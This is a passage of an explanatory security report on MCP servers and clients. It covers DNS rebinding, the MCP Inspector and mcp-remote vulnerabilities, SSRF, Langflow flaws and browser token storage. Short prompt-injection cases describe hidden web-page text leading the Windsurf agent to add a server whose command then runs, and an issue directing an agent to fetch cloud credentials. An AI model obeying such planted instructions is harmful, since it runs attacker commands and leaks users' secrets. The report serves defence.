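Before a web page can send a request with a JSON body or unusual headers, the browser checks whether the receiving program accepts such requests from the page's origin. The July 2026 revision requires such headers on every MCP request over HTTP, so a server that enforces them is fairly safe from simple forgeries. DNS rebinding, described earlier, bypasses this check. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* explains that the browser lets the script through because the page's origin has not changed.

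The local program can still detect the trick. The browser writes the name the page asked for into the `Host` header, so a rebinding request arrives with `attacker.example` in that header, and the program can refuse any request that doesn't use one of its own local names. It can also compare the `Origin` header with a list of permitted sites. A script cannot forge either header. Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, a server has to answer an invalid `Origin` with status 403, but it may accept a request without an `Origin`, since ordinary clients don't send one. Browsers also leave it out of some requests, which is a good reason to check `Host` as well.

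Programs outside a browser can set both headers to any value, so only authentication protects against them. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that local servers communicate over standard input and output, which only the client can reach. A server that needs HTTP should require a token or use a Unix domain socket, a local connection point that the operating system can protect with file permissions.

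| Route to the local program | Does listening only on `localhost` stop it? | Do `Host` and `Origin` checks stop it? | Does a secret token stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page sends a forged request | No | Yes, if the browser sends a header that gives the page away | Yes |
| A web page uses DNS rebinding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another device on the same network connects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another program on the same computer connects | No | No | Only if that program cannot read the token |

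Browsers could block these requests themselves, but they have been slow to do so. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), an analysis for Oligo Security, describes a 19-year-old gap in how browsers treat the address `0.0.0.0`. On many machines this address reaches local programs, and in June 2025 Chromium and Firefox still let public websites use it. Later that year Chrome began asking for the user's permission before a public site could contact the local network or the user's own computer. This also helps against DNS rebinding, because the browser checks the address it is connecting to. Developers still cannot rely on the prompt, since people use other browsers and may click "Allow" without understanding the question.

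### MCP Inspector and the missing login

MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing MCP servers. The developer works in a web page, and a small program called a proxy passes messages between that page and the server under test. To start a local server, the page sends the proxy the command to run. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check that the command came from the Inspector's own page.

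Any other page could therefore send the same instruction. If a developer opened a hostile site while the Inspector was running, the site could name a command and the proxy would run it with the developer's permissions. Lumelsky demonstrated this through both `0.0.0.0` and DNS rebinding. Many developers may not have known that the proxy was running, because `mcp dev`, a command that the official Python kit recommended to beginners, started it automatically. Lumelsky also found copies of the Inspector that anyone on the internet could reach, which an attacker could exploit without a web page.

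The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. A researcher first reported it on 26 March 2025, and Oligo also reported it on 18 April. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), dates from 13 June. In version 0.14.1, the maintainers added checks on the `Host` and `Origin` headers and a session token that the proxy requires by default. Some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so a developer who updates only the main copy can remain exposed.

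The token stops other sites but not a hostile script inside the Inspector's own page, because such a script could read the token and then make the proxy run any command. According to the security guidance, a malicious MCP server could get a script into a web-based client during the OAuth login by supplying JavaScript where the client expects the address of a login page. The guidance therefore recommends that proxies sandbox the programs they start and ask for further approval before running dangerous commands.

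### mcp-remote and the unchecked address

In 2025 many hosts could connect only to local servers. The program `mcp-remote` ran on the user's computer, looked like a local server to the host, and forwarded the host's messages to a remote server. It also handled the OAuth login, opening the user's browser at the consent address given in the remote server's metadata.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 opened this address without checking it. On Windows, the address passed through PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands, and PowerShell treated parts of a specially written address as commands. A malicious server could therefore run any command on the user's computer. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had limited control over what they did.

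An attack exploiting CVE-2025-6514, a flaw with a severity score of 9.6, came before any consent page or tool call, so the user had no chance to refuse it. PKCE and the audience check could not stop it either, because the client did not yet have an authorisation code or token. Users connecting to a legitimate server over unencrypted HTTP could also be attacked, since someone on the same network could replace the server's reply.

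The official TypeScript kit checked that the address had the form of a URL but not that it was a web address, and URLs can also refer to local files or scripts. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. Under the current guidance, every client MUST accept only `https` addresses, except for `http` on the user's own machine during development, and MUST NOT use a command shell to open them. The second rule is stronger, because a shell may interpret part of an otherwise normal-looking address as a command.

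### Who supplied the command?

The Inspector's proxy was dangerous because it started whatever program a request named. Every host that supports local servers contains a similar function. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this function is a flaw in MCP itself. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it a "critical, systemic vulnerability".

The official development kit runs the command and arguments that the host gives it. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security found products that let outsiders supply the command, and ran its own commands on six live platforms. It proposed that the kits accept only commands from a fixed list, or at least require developers to set a flag acknowledging the danger. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the design, called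 the behaviour "expected" and said that checking the input was the developer's responsibility. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* adds that Anthropic quietly changed its guidance to recommend using adapters that run commands this way "with caution".

The maintainers set out a similar view in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. A local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and a client already controls the server it starts, so the kit does not try to protect either from the other. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO compared starting a local server to installing a package from npm. The comparison is accurate but offers little reassurance, because npm packages can be malicious, as `postmark-mcp` was.

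Knowing who supplies the command resolves much of the disagreement. If the small firm's owner types one into the host's settings, nobody gains any power, because the owner could have run the same command in a terminal. A kit that refused unfamiliar commands would mostly get in the owner's way.

The case is different when the command comes from someone with no right to run programs on the machine. Letta, a platform for building agents, lets customers connect MCP servers through a web form. The form offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted commands to start local ones. OX Security's researchers altered a request after it left the form and ran a command on Letta's production machines. Customers have no right to run programs on Letta's computers, so its software should have refused the request regardless of which options the form offered.

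A web page could make the code editor Windsurf run a command without asking the user. The editor's agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. Instructions hidden in the page led the agent to add an entry, and the editor ran the entry's command. The remedy here is to block the agent's access to that file or to ask the user before starting any new server.

Installation links fall in between, because a stranger writes the command and the user accepts it with one click. The guidance says that a client that offers one-click installation MUST show the whole command, warn that it will run code, and wait for approval. That gives a programmer a fair chance of spotting a bad command, but the firm's owner probably would not recognise one.

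OX Security is right that many developers confused these situations, and adding a flag with an alarming name would have taken little work. Its claim that a list of permitted commands in the kits would instantly protect every product built on them is less convincing. In one of its own cases, Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. The researchers got around this in one step by using a permitted program's option to run other commands. A safe list would therefore have to specify the arguments as well as the program names.

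The report's 150 million downloads and "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances count software that contains the function, but an attack also requires a way for outsiders to reach it. GitHub's installation, for example, withstood the tests. SecurityWeek writes that more than ten serious vulnerabilities were patched, but OX Security's own table marks only three of its ten entries as patched. Still, so many separate teams have made the same mistake with this function that its maintainers have good reason to make it easier to use safely, even if each team is responsible for its own mistake.

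### Requests to internal addresses

Many MCP tools fetch something from the web, such as a page of documentation. If the server lets the caller choose the address, the caller can choose one inside the operator's network. The firewall does not help, because the request comes from a machine behind it. This is server-side request forgery, as in the earlier example of a client that followed a malicious server's metadata, except that here the server makes the request.

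Suppose the firm's repository server runs in the cloud and has a tool for reading linked web pages. A stranger files an issue containing an instruction for the agent to read `169.254.169.254`, the cloud credentials address from the earlier example. The agent calls the tool, and the server fetches the credentials and returns them as an ordinary result. The attacker still needs a way to get them out of the conversation. If the server accepts anonymous callers, however, the attacker can call the tool directly and read the reply. Some clouds release credentials only to requests with a special header, which a simple fetching tool would not send. Internal databases and administration pages often have no such protection.

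In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found all of them:

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which address a request would finally reach, and did not restrict redirects. By altering part of a path, a caller could send the request elsewhere. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, scored 8.0 and affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.
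- JPMorgan Chase published a server for searching documentation with two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list and the other fetched any URL. The bank had adapted the code from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's URL at all, so the flaw came in with the changes.
- Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, let callers set the address for its connection to Google. It now accepts only Google's own API hosts.
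- France's digital directorate, DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed the same type of flaw in their servers.

Google's advisory is public, but much of the detail about the others comes from Mohiuddin, who also says that five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce this flaw, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that the mistake isn't limited to one library or to inexperienced teams, but not how common it is, because nobody has said how many servers Mohiuddin examined without finding it.

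A server cannot prevent the attack just by searching the URL for forbidden addresses. The same numerical address can be written in several ways, a harmless-looking site can redirect to an internal one, and a domain can point to a public address during the check and a private one a moment later. The last method is DNS rebinding, used against a server instead of a browser. A server can instead look up the name once, check the resulting address, connect to that address, and repeat the process at every redirect. If the tool needs only a few sites, allowing only those sites is simpler and safer. The guidance also suggests sending all outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations, which still works when a developer forgets the check in one tool, as at JPMorgan.

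### Langflow: from anonymous login to running code

Langflow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, lets people build agents by connecting ready-made blocks. It can start MCP servers and stores the credentials its agents use, so whoever controls a Langflow installation can often reach the connected services.

On 28 October 2026 IBM disclosed two flaws in Langflow that attackers could exploit without an account, each with a severity score of 9.8. The first was an automatic login, on by default so that someone trying Langflow on a laptop would not have to create a password. It gave a session with full administrator rights to anyone who could send a request to Langflow's address (CVE-2026-93680). The second let an attacker run code on the machine (CVE-2026-110186). *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes the two as a chain, though an attacker may not have needed the automatic login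 first, since the second flaw requires no account either.

IBM had described a clearer chain in an earlier bulletin, for CVE-2026-9198. The attacker first collected an administrator token from the automatic login, then sent code to a function meant to check whether the code was valid. Python runs some parts of a function's definition when it processes the definition, before the function is called. The checker processed the definitions this way, so it ran the code it was supposed to inspect. A safe checker would analyse the text without executing it, or run in an isolated process.

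Langflow's automatic login had caused trouble for months. OX Security reported in January 2026 that any visitor could obtain a session token and use it to add an MCP server with a command of their choice. It counted 915 Langflow installations on the public internet. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warned that Langflow issued administrator tokens without a login and that loose cross-origin rules might let websites read them. If so, a web page may have been able to reach even an installation that listens only on its owner's laptop. Trent writes that earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous callers. The shorter life gives little protection, because an attacker can request another token.

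Other parts of Langflow had similar faults. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists a way to bypass the rule that only the local machine could add MCP servers. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were already using CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that needed no login. The October flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Langflow* that IBM offers no workaround, so operators have to install version 1.13.0. Operators who cannot upgrade immediately should at least take the installation off the public internet.

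### How many servers have flaws like these?

The best-known estimate, from Oliveira and Fiser of TrendAI in *Hunt Them All*, is that between 600 and 1,650 of about 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability, with 770 as the most likely figure. They did not count a missing login as a vulnerability, because missing logins are so common among MCP servers.

They reached the estimate in four steps:

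1. An agent based on Google's Gemini read the source code and reported 17,558 possible vulnerabilities.
2. The same model, with stricter instructions, reduced these to just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew 2,287 of the remaining reports at random, and an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 438.
4. The researchers checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

More than half of the 438 were real features of the code but made no difference in context. For example, the agent flagged that an attacker could change a database through a tool that already let every caller change it. SQL injection, in which a caller's text becomes part of a database command, was the most common of the 93 confirmed cases (26%). Developers can prevent it by passing the text to the database separately from the command. The next most common were flaws that let a caller run code (22.5%), often because the server pasted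 an argument into a command line, and path traversal (19%), in which a file name leads out of the permitted folder. A server can prevent path traversal by working out the full path and checking that it is still inside the folder.

Oliveira and Fiser name three sources of error. Sampling error gives a range of 630 to 940. The human reviewers may also have misjudged some cases, and Oliveira and Fiser put this error at about 10% either way. The largest uncertainty is how many real vulnerabilities the Claude agent rejected. Nobody checked the 1,849 reports it rejected, so the researchers assumed that it had kept between 60% and 100% of the real vulnerabilities. This assumption accounts for most of the upper end of the overall range.

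The central figure also has a problem that they do not mention. The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the sampled *reports*, but they multiply this share by the number of *repositories*:

93 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 4.1%, and 4.1% × 19,000 ≈ 770

Applying the same share to the roughly 15,000 reports from which the sample came gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The confirmed cases appear to come from only 68 repositories, some with more than one vulnerability, so the number of vulnerable repositories would be lower, perhaps 450 or fewer. But these estimates leave out any vulnerabilities that Gemini missed in the first step or Claude missed in the third. The published range is therefore a reasonable guide to little more than the order of magnitude, which is a few per cent of repositories.

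The estimate also does not measure how many people are at risk. Anyone can publish a repository, and many of these servers may have no users besides their author. Langflow, by contrast, would count as one repository, although OX Security found hundreds of public installations of it.

Oliveira and Fiser also found signs of AI-written code, such as emoji, decorative dividers and heavy error handling, in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories, compared with at least 20% overall. The overall share ranged from about 8% to 50% depending on which sign they used, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI-written servers are less safe.

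## Why should access tokens stay out of the browser?

Many AI applications run as web pages, so an MCP client may be JavaScript code in a browser tab. If an attacker gets a script into that page, the script can read the page's access tokens or obtain new ones. Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, in *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, therefore recommend that applications with sensitive data keep their tokens on a server. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the document as RFC 10017, a Best Current Practice, on 21 August 2026 (RFC Editor, *BCP 212, RFC 10017 on OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, 2026). The advice covers any OAuth client that runs in a browser, including MCP clients.

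### What a malicious script can reach

Browsers separate sites by origin, so a script running on `attacker.example` cannot read what `assistant.example` has stored. Within one page, however, the browser gives every script the same access, whoever wrote it.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) happens when a site displays outside text without neutralising a script inside it, as in the earlier example of an issue title. A browser-based MCP client displays a lot of outside text, such as emails, issue titles and the model's own answers. A script can also arrive in a library or analytics tool that the page loads from another company. The browser runs that code with the page's rights, so an attacker who alters the code can control every site that loads it.

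Developers can reduce the risk by neutralising all outside text, sending the browser a Content Security Policy (a set of rules about which scripts may run), and having the browser check the hash of each library. Parecki and colleagues recommend all three measures but warn that an attacker may still find a way in. They therefore consider how much damage a malicious script can do once it is running, assuming that it "has the same privileges as the legitimate application code".

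This premise limits what any storage method inside the browser can achieve:

| Where the page keeps a token | How long the token stays there | What a malicious script can do |
|---|---|---|
| `localStorage` | Until the page or the user deletes it | Read it from any tab of the same origin |
| `sessionStorage` | Until the tab closes | Read it in that tab |
| IndexedDB, a small database in the browser | Until the page or the user deletes it | Read it from any tab of the same origin |
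| A private variable in the page's code | Until the page reloads | Replace a built-in function that the code relies on, and catch the token when the code passes it to that function |
| A Web Worker, a background script with its own memory | Until the page closes | Ask the worker to use the token, without seeing it |

Of these options, a Web Worker protects an existing token best. Some applications keep the refresh token in a worker and give the page only the access token. But a script that cannot read existing tokens may still be able to request new ones.

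### Stealing the tokens the page already has

In the simplest attack, a script runs once, copies the tokens and sends them to the attacker. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, the access token expires after 10 minutes and the refresh token after 8 hours. An attacker with only the access token has at most 10 minutes to use it, but one with the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so short access token lifetimes help little.

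Refresh-token rotation is meant to limit this. It does not prevent theft, but it often reveals it. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and retires the old one. If a thief and the page hold the same refresh token, whichever uses it second presents a retired token. The server can then detect that the token has been copied and cancel its replacement too.

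A more patient attacker can avoid detection. The script stays in the page and repeatedly sends the attacker the latest tokens, perhaps every ten seconds. The attacker waits until the user closes the page or goes offline, then uses the latest refresh token. The page never presents that token, so the authorization server has no reuse to detect. The script can also delete the page's own copy of the token so that the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to leave.

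How long the thief can continue depends on the authorization server. If its refresh tokens have a fixed expiry, the server MUST NOT extend that expiry when it rotates them, so in the example the thief has to stop 8 hours after the user's login. But the RFC also lets a server set no fixed expiry and instead expire refresh tokens after a period without use. A thief who keeps using the token could then keep access until somebody revokes it, so a fixed limit is safer.

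A third defence, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), binds a token to a key. The client creates a key pair and shows the authorization server the public key, and the server ties the token to that key. With every request, the client then sends a short statement signed with the private key. For a call to the mail server, it would contain roughly this:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
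  "iat": "<time of signing>",
  "jti": "<random value>",
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The mail server checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and that the method and address match the request. A copied token is useless without the private key, and the browser can create that key in a form that scripts can use but not export. DPoP therefore stops both kinds of theft described so far, if the authorization server and the MCP server support it. But while the page is open, the attacker's script can still have the browser sign statements for the attacker's requests.

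### Getting new tokens without the user noticing

A script can run a new OAuth login instead of using the page's tokens. Suppose the firm's owner uses a browser-based client at `assistant.example` and is still logged in at `auth.example.com`, which controls access to the repository server.

1. The script adds an invisible frame to the page and opens the consent address of `auth.example.com` in it.
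2. The browser attaches the owner's session cookie for `auth.example.com`.
3. The authorization server recognises the owner and an application the owner has already approved, so it skips the consent page.
4. It redirects the frame to the client's registered address on `assistant.example`, with an authorization code.
5. The frame now has the same origin as the page, so the script can read the code and send it to the attacker.
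6. The attacker redeems the code for a new access token and perhaps a refresh token.

None of the defences against token theft stops this attack. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login and knows the verifier. Short lifetimes and rotation don't help because the attacker has a fresh set of tokens, separate from the page's own. DPoP fails because the attacker can bind the new tokens to their own key. Parecki and colleagues consider this the most dangerous attack on an application that handles OAuth in the browser, and they know of no practical defence for such an application.

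The attack works only if the user is logged in at the authorization server and the server allows silent logins. Many servers allow them because applications use them to restore a session when a page loads. The server could block its pages from loading in a frame, but the script could open a pop-up window instead. The server could also require consent every time, but this would interrupt users so often that many would approve without reading.

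Some developers have tried to block the attack with a Service Worker, a background script that can intercept the page's network requests. The worker holds the tokens and blocks any request that would start a new login. But the malicious script can unregister the worker. An unregistered worker keeps running for pages that are already open, but it can't block a login in a newly opened frame.

### Sending requests from the open page

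The attacker may not need a token. The script can call the mail server as the page does and read the reply. It can attach any token the page attaches, and if a worker or the browser adds the credential to the page's requests, it adds it to the script's requests too. Short lifetimes, rotation and DPoP make no difference because the receiving server cannot tell these requests from genuine ones. The DPoP specification explicitly excludes this attack from what it is meant to prevent.

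Parecki and colleagues call the result client hijacking and rank it as less severe than token theft. A hijacker has to work through the user's browser, which restricts what the hijacker can do. For example, a server can use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) to limit which origins' pages can read its replies. A thief with the token can send requests from any computer without a browser, so CORS has no effect.

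### Three places to keep the tokens

The RFC compares three designs. In the safest, called a backend for frontend, the application's server handles the whole login and stores every token. The browser gets only a session cookie. When the owner looks for invoices, the page sends the request to the backend with this cookie. The backend looks up the owner's token for the mail server, replaces the cookie with it, forwards the request and returns the reply to the page.

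This design prevents silent logins because the backend has its own credentials. The authorization server redeems a code only for a client that proves its identity. An MCP backend can do that with signed token requests, as described earlier, but a script in the page cannot. The authorization server must also ask for consent before it trusts a new client. Otherwise an attacker could register a separate client without such credentials and use it to run the silent login.

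*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, 2025), the draft that became the RFC, gives rules for the cookie. The backend MUST mark it `Secure`, so the browser sends it only over an encrypted connection, and `HttpOnly`, so scripts cannot read it. The backend SHOULD also set `SameSite=Strict`, which stops the browser from sending the cookie with requests that other sites start, and begin the cookie's name with `__Host`, which prevents subdomains from sharing it. The last two are recommended rather than required only so that existing systems can comply, and a new application has no good reason to omit them.

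In the second design, a token-mediating backend also handles the login and keeps the refresh token, but it gives the access token to the page, which calls the MCP servers directly. This saves the operator from forwarding all the traffic. However, a malicious script can steal the access token or ask the backend for the latest one. DPoP is hard to add because the backend obtains the token while the browser uses it, a split the DPoP standard does not cover.

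In the third design, the page does everything without a backend. It cannot keep a secret of its own, because anyone can read the code that the browser downloads. Older applications of this kind received the access token in the web address, where it could remain in the browser's history and spread to the user's other devices. The RFC forbids that method and requires an authorization code with PKCE, but all four attacks still work.

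| Attack by a script in the page | Backend keeps all tokens | Backend passes on access tokens | Browser holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft of tokens | Closed | Open for access tokens | Open |
| Continuous theft | Closed | Open for access tokens | Open |
| Silent login for new tokens | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Requests through the open page | Open | Open | Open |
| Longest-lasting thing the attacker can take away | Nothing | An access token, valid for minutes to hours | A refresh token, often valid for hours or days |

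For business applications, sensitive applications and any that handle personal data, Parecki and colleagues strongly recommend the backend that keeps all tokens, and they do not recommend the browser-only design. The middle design is for cases where the operator cannot forward every request. An AI application connected to a mailbox almost always handles personal data, so the strong recommendation applies to most browser-based MCP clients.

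### One script and three servers

Suppose the firm's owner uses a browser-only client connected to the mail, repository and payment servers, each of which now requires its own access token. A stranger files an issue with a script in its title, and the client displays the title without sanitising it. The script reads all three tokens from `localStorage` and sends them to the stranger.

The audience check does not help, because the stranger can present each token to the server it is meant for. Scopes limit the damage from the repository token if it allows only reading. The mail token gives the stranger access to the mailbox, and the payment token lets them spend money through the payment server. The payment company's API key stays safe because the payment server's operator holds it and never sends it to the browser.

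Like prompt injection, this attack can begin with an issue that a stranger wrote, but the script calls the servers without going through the model, so the model's resistance to hostile instructions can't stop it. The host's approval dialogs don't protect the owner either. The stolen tokens work from the stranger's computer, where no dialog appears, and a script that stays in the page can click "Approve" if the dialog is part of that page.

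If a backend kept all the tokens, the same script would find none to steal. It could still send requests to the backend to search the mailbox or make a payment while the owner had the page open.

### What the backend costs and what it gains

A backend is one more server to secure, and it is an attractive target because it stores all users' tokens in one place, rather than on their own computers as a browser-only client does. An attacker who breaks in may get all of them. The backend can also use one customer's stored token for another customer's request, a flaw that Huang and colleagues found in MCP servers. If an outside company runs the backend, that company can read everything that passes through it.

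The cookie also reintroduces the risk of cross-site request forgery, which the backend MUST defend against, because the browser attaches the cookie automatically. `SameSite=Strict` is enough only if no other application shares the site, since browsers treat `blog.example.com` and `assistant.example.com` as the same site. An attacker who takes over the blog could send requests that carry the cookie. A backend can stop them by requiring a custom header on each request, so that the browser's permission check described earlier blocks requests from other origins.

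Forwarding requests through the backend is risky if a caller can choose the destination, because the backend sends the owner's token there too. The RFC therefore requires a list of permitted destinations. Such a list is easy to maintain for a shop with two or three fixed services but harder for an MCP client, whose users may add any server. The client could keep a separate list for each user and send each token only to the server it was issued for. It would also have to block internal addresses, which a user could otherwise add as servers.

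The strongest objection to moving access tokens out of the browser is that an attacker who can act through the page may not need one. A payment takes a second, and the user will usually have the page open for longer than that, so moving the tokens does little by itself to prevent a quick theft.

Keeping tokens in a backend helps more against slower attacks. An attacker who steals a refresh token from the browser can read the firm's mail from another country for hours or days, even after the owner has closed the laptop. If the backend holds the tokens, a malicious script can act only while the page is open, though a script stored in an issue title will run again whenever the page displays that title. Once the developer removes the script, the attacker has no token to use.

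The attacker also has to work within the backend's rules. The backend can allow only certain operations, limit how many messages the user sends in an hour and look for unusual patterns. For payments to a new account, it can require confirmation on the user's phone, where a script in the page cannot approve the payment. An operator who adds none of these rules gets only part of the backend's benefit.

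### Browser extensions

The RFC's four attacks begin with a script in the page. A browser extension can have wider access. With the right permissions, it can read and change pages on many sites and read their cookies, including those marked `HttpOnly`. A backend keeps its tokens out of the extension's reach, but the extension can still copy the session cookie and use it elsewhere.

Attackers already steal session tokens from the browsers of people who use AI applications. LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* describes extensions that posed as improvements to ChatGPT and sent users' session tokens to a remote server, without exploiting any flaw in ChatGPT. Fifteen were in Chrome's official store and one was in Microsoft Edge's, and SecurityWeek reported that all were still available on 26 January 2026. One had the Chrome store's "featured" label, which users could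 reasonably take as a sign of quality.

The extensions had only about 900 downloads between them, so the direct harm was probably small. But the security company Bitdefender warns that a stolen session may give access to connected services such as Slack or GitHub, not just the chat history. The thief would not need a Slack token, because the AI application holds one and acts for whoever has the session.

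A larger case followed in April. ThaiCERT's *Over 100 Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Stealing Google Tokens* (2026) reports that the security company Socket found more than 100 extensions in Chrome's store that stole Google tokens and hijacked Telegram accounts. They were offered as tools for Telegram, YouTube and TikTok or as slot games. A web developer can do little about extensions, but an employer can restrict which ones its staff install, as LayerX advises.

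### Malware that copies cookies

Malware on the computer can bypass the browser's separation of origins. Infostealers search a user's files for browser profiles and copy the tokens and cookies in them. Browsers do not guarantee that they encrypt the data they store on disk. Even a key that scripts cannot export may be stored in an ordinary file, so malware that copies both the key and the token can defeat DPoP.

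An application could encrypt its tokens before storing them, but it would need to keep the encryption key off the disk that holds the tokens. A backend can do this by storing its tokens in an encrypted cookie and keeping the key on the server. Someone who steals the cookie cannot extract the tokens, but can still send the cookie to the backend and take over the session.

Infostealer families such as LummaC2 have become increasingly good at collecting cookies (Google, 2026). Malware with enough access can read the browser's memory as well as its files, and Google concludes that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. Websites have mostly tried to detect stolen cookies after the theft, for example when a session continues from an unfamiliar place, but persistent attackers have often avoided detection.

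### Sessions bound to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) use hardware to limit how long a stolen cookie works. After a login, the website asks the browser to create a key pair in a security chip (the Trusted Platform Module on Windows or the Secure Enclave on a Mac) and register the public key. The website then issues short-lived cookies. When one expires, the browser has to prove that it still has the private key to get another. A thief can copy the current cookie but not the key, so the copy soon stops working. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track a person across sites.

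The feature became generally usable during 2026, mostly in one browser:

- Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives Chrome 145 as the first version with support, while Google's announcement in April names Chrome 146. Chrome introduced the feature gradually, which may explain the difference.
- On 28 May, Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the protection was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows.
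- Support on Macs began with Chrome 147 and was still reaching users in stages in August, according to Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. A browser without support ignores the invitation and continues with an ordinary cookie.
- When Chrome's developers announced their plan to release the feature, in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the teams behind the Firefox and Safari engines had not taken a position on it. Reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, had open objections. They preferred a more basic design that would be easier to adapt later.

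Few websites outside Google use device-bound session credentials yet. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, describes one of the first, a service that collects browsers' security reports. It has offered the protection at every login since 1 September, and three weeks later 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device. Its customers are mostly developers and security professionals, so an ordinary website might see a different share. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft but gives no figure that outsiders could check.

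W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* specification is not meant to stop an attacker who is still on the user's device. Such an attacker can use the session there, just as a script can use an open page. Its protection also assumes that the device was not already compromised when the browser registered the key. Chromium's developers accept these limits. They want to force malware to act on the victim's own computer, where security software has a better chance of catching it.

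Device binding protects cookies but not access tokens that a page keeps in `localStorage`. It therefore does little for a browser-only MCP client, whose tokens malware can copy and use until they expire. Device binding can help a lot when a backend keeps all the tokens, because the session cookie is then the only credential in the browser.

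## What more is at risk when a browser holds a signing key?

A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires or somebody revokes it, but a cryptocurrency wallet's signing key has no such deadline, and the owner usually cannot reverse payments signed with it. Moving the key out of the browser prevents a thief from copying it there, but an attacker who controls the page can still trick the owner into signing the wrong payment.

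### How a key differs from a token

Anyone with the matching public key can check a signing key's signatures without contacting an issuer. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, those computers accept a payment if the signature is valid and the account holds enough money. They cannot tell whether the owner or a thief signed it.

| | Access token | Signing key of a blockchain wallet |
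|---|---|---|
| Usual lifetime | Minutes to hours | No expiry |
| Who can cancel it | The authorization server | Nobody |
| What the owner does after a theft | Asks the issuer to revoke it | Moves the money to a new key before the thief takes it |
| Whether the owner can undo a wrong payment | Sometimes, through the bank or payment company | Rarely, unless the recipient agrees |

Some signing keys are less dangerous. The keys behind DPoP and device-bound sessions only support a login, and a server can stop accepting them.

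### Using a key without possessing it

Web pages can create and use keys through the browser's Web Cryptography interface. A page that creates a key receives a `CryptoKey` object, which refers to the key without revealing it. If the page marks the key as non-extractable, the browser prevents any script from reading the key itself. The page can keep the object in IndexedDB and use it again on later visits. As with DPoP, malware on the computer may still be able to copy the key from the disk.

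Suppose the small firm pays some suppliers in digital currency from a page at `pay.example`, which holds a non-extractable key. An attacker then injects a script into the page through cross-site scripting.

1. The script fetches the key object from IndexedDB, as the page's own code does.
2. It asks the browser to export the key, and the browser refuses.
3. It writes a payment to the stranger's account and asks the browser to sign it. The browser does so, because it cannot tell this script from the page's own code.
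4. It sends the signed payment to the stranger, who submits it from another computer.
5. It opens a window from `attacker.example` and passes the key object to it. The new page stores the object under its own origin.

The stranger can now use the key without having a copy of it. Every new signature still has to come from the browser on the owner's device, so the stranger cannot make one while that device is off. The stranger also cannot change the amount or recipient of a payment that the browser has already signed.

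Signatures that the script has already collected keep working while the laptop is off, and the script chose any expiry dates in them. Removing the script from `pay.example` does not end the attack either. According to W3C's *Web Cryptography Level 2* (2025), a draft of the interface's next version, a site cannot take back a key object it has shared with another origin, and the browser may sign with it whenever the user visits the attacker's site. The firm should therefore treat the key as stolen and move its money to a new key.

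This weakness has been known since at least 2014, when a participant in a W3C discussion wrote that making keys non-extractable "does not actually fix the situation".

Non-extractable keys also have a drawback for wallets, because a user who clears the browser's storage may destroy them. A user who loses a login key can register a new one, but losing a key that controls money may mean losing the money. Wallets commonly solve this with a recovery phrase, a list of words from which software can recompute the keys, though anyone else who obtains the words can recompute the keys too.

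### Trust Wallet and the stolen recovery phrases

Trust Wallet's users hold their own keys. Verichains' *Trust Wallet Browser Extension Breach* explains that the wallet's Chrome extension stored encrypted recovery phrases on users' computers. Once a user typed the password to unlock the extension, malicious code inside it could decrypt the phrases.

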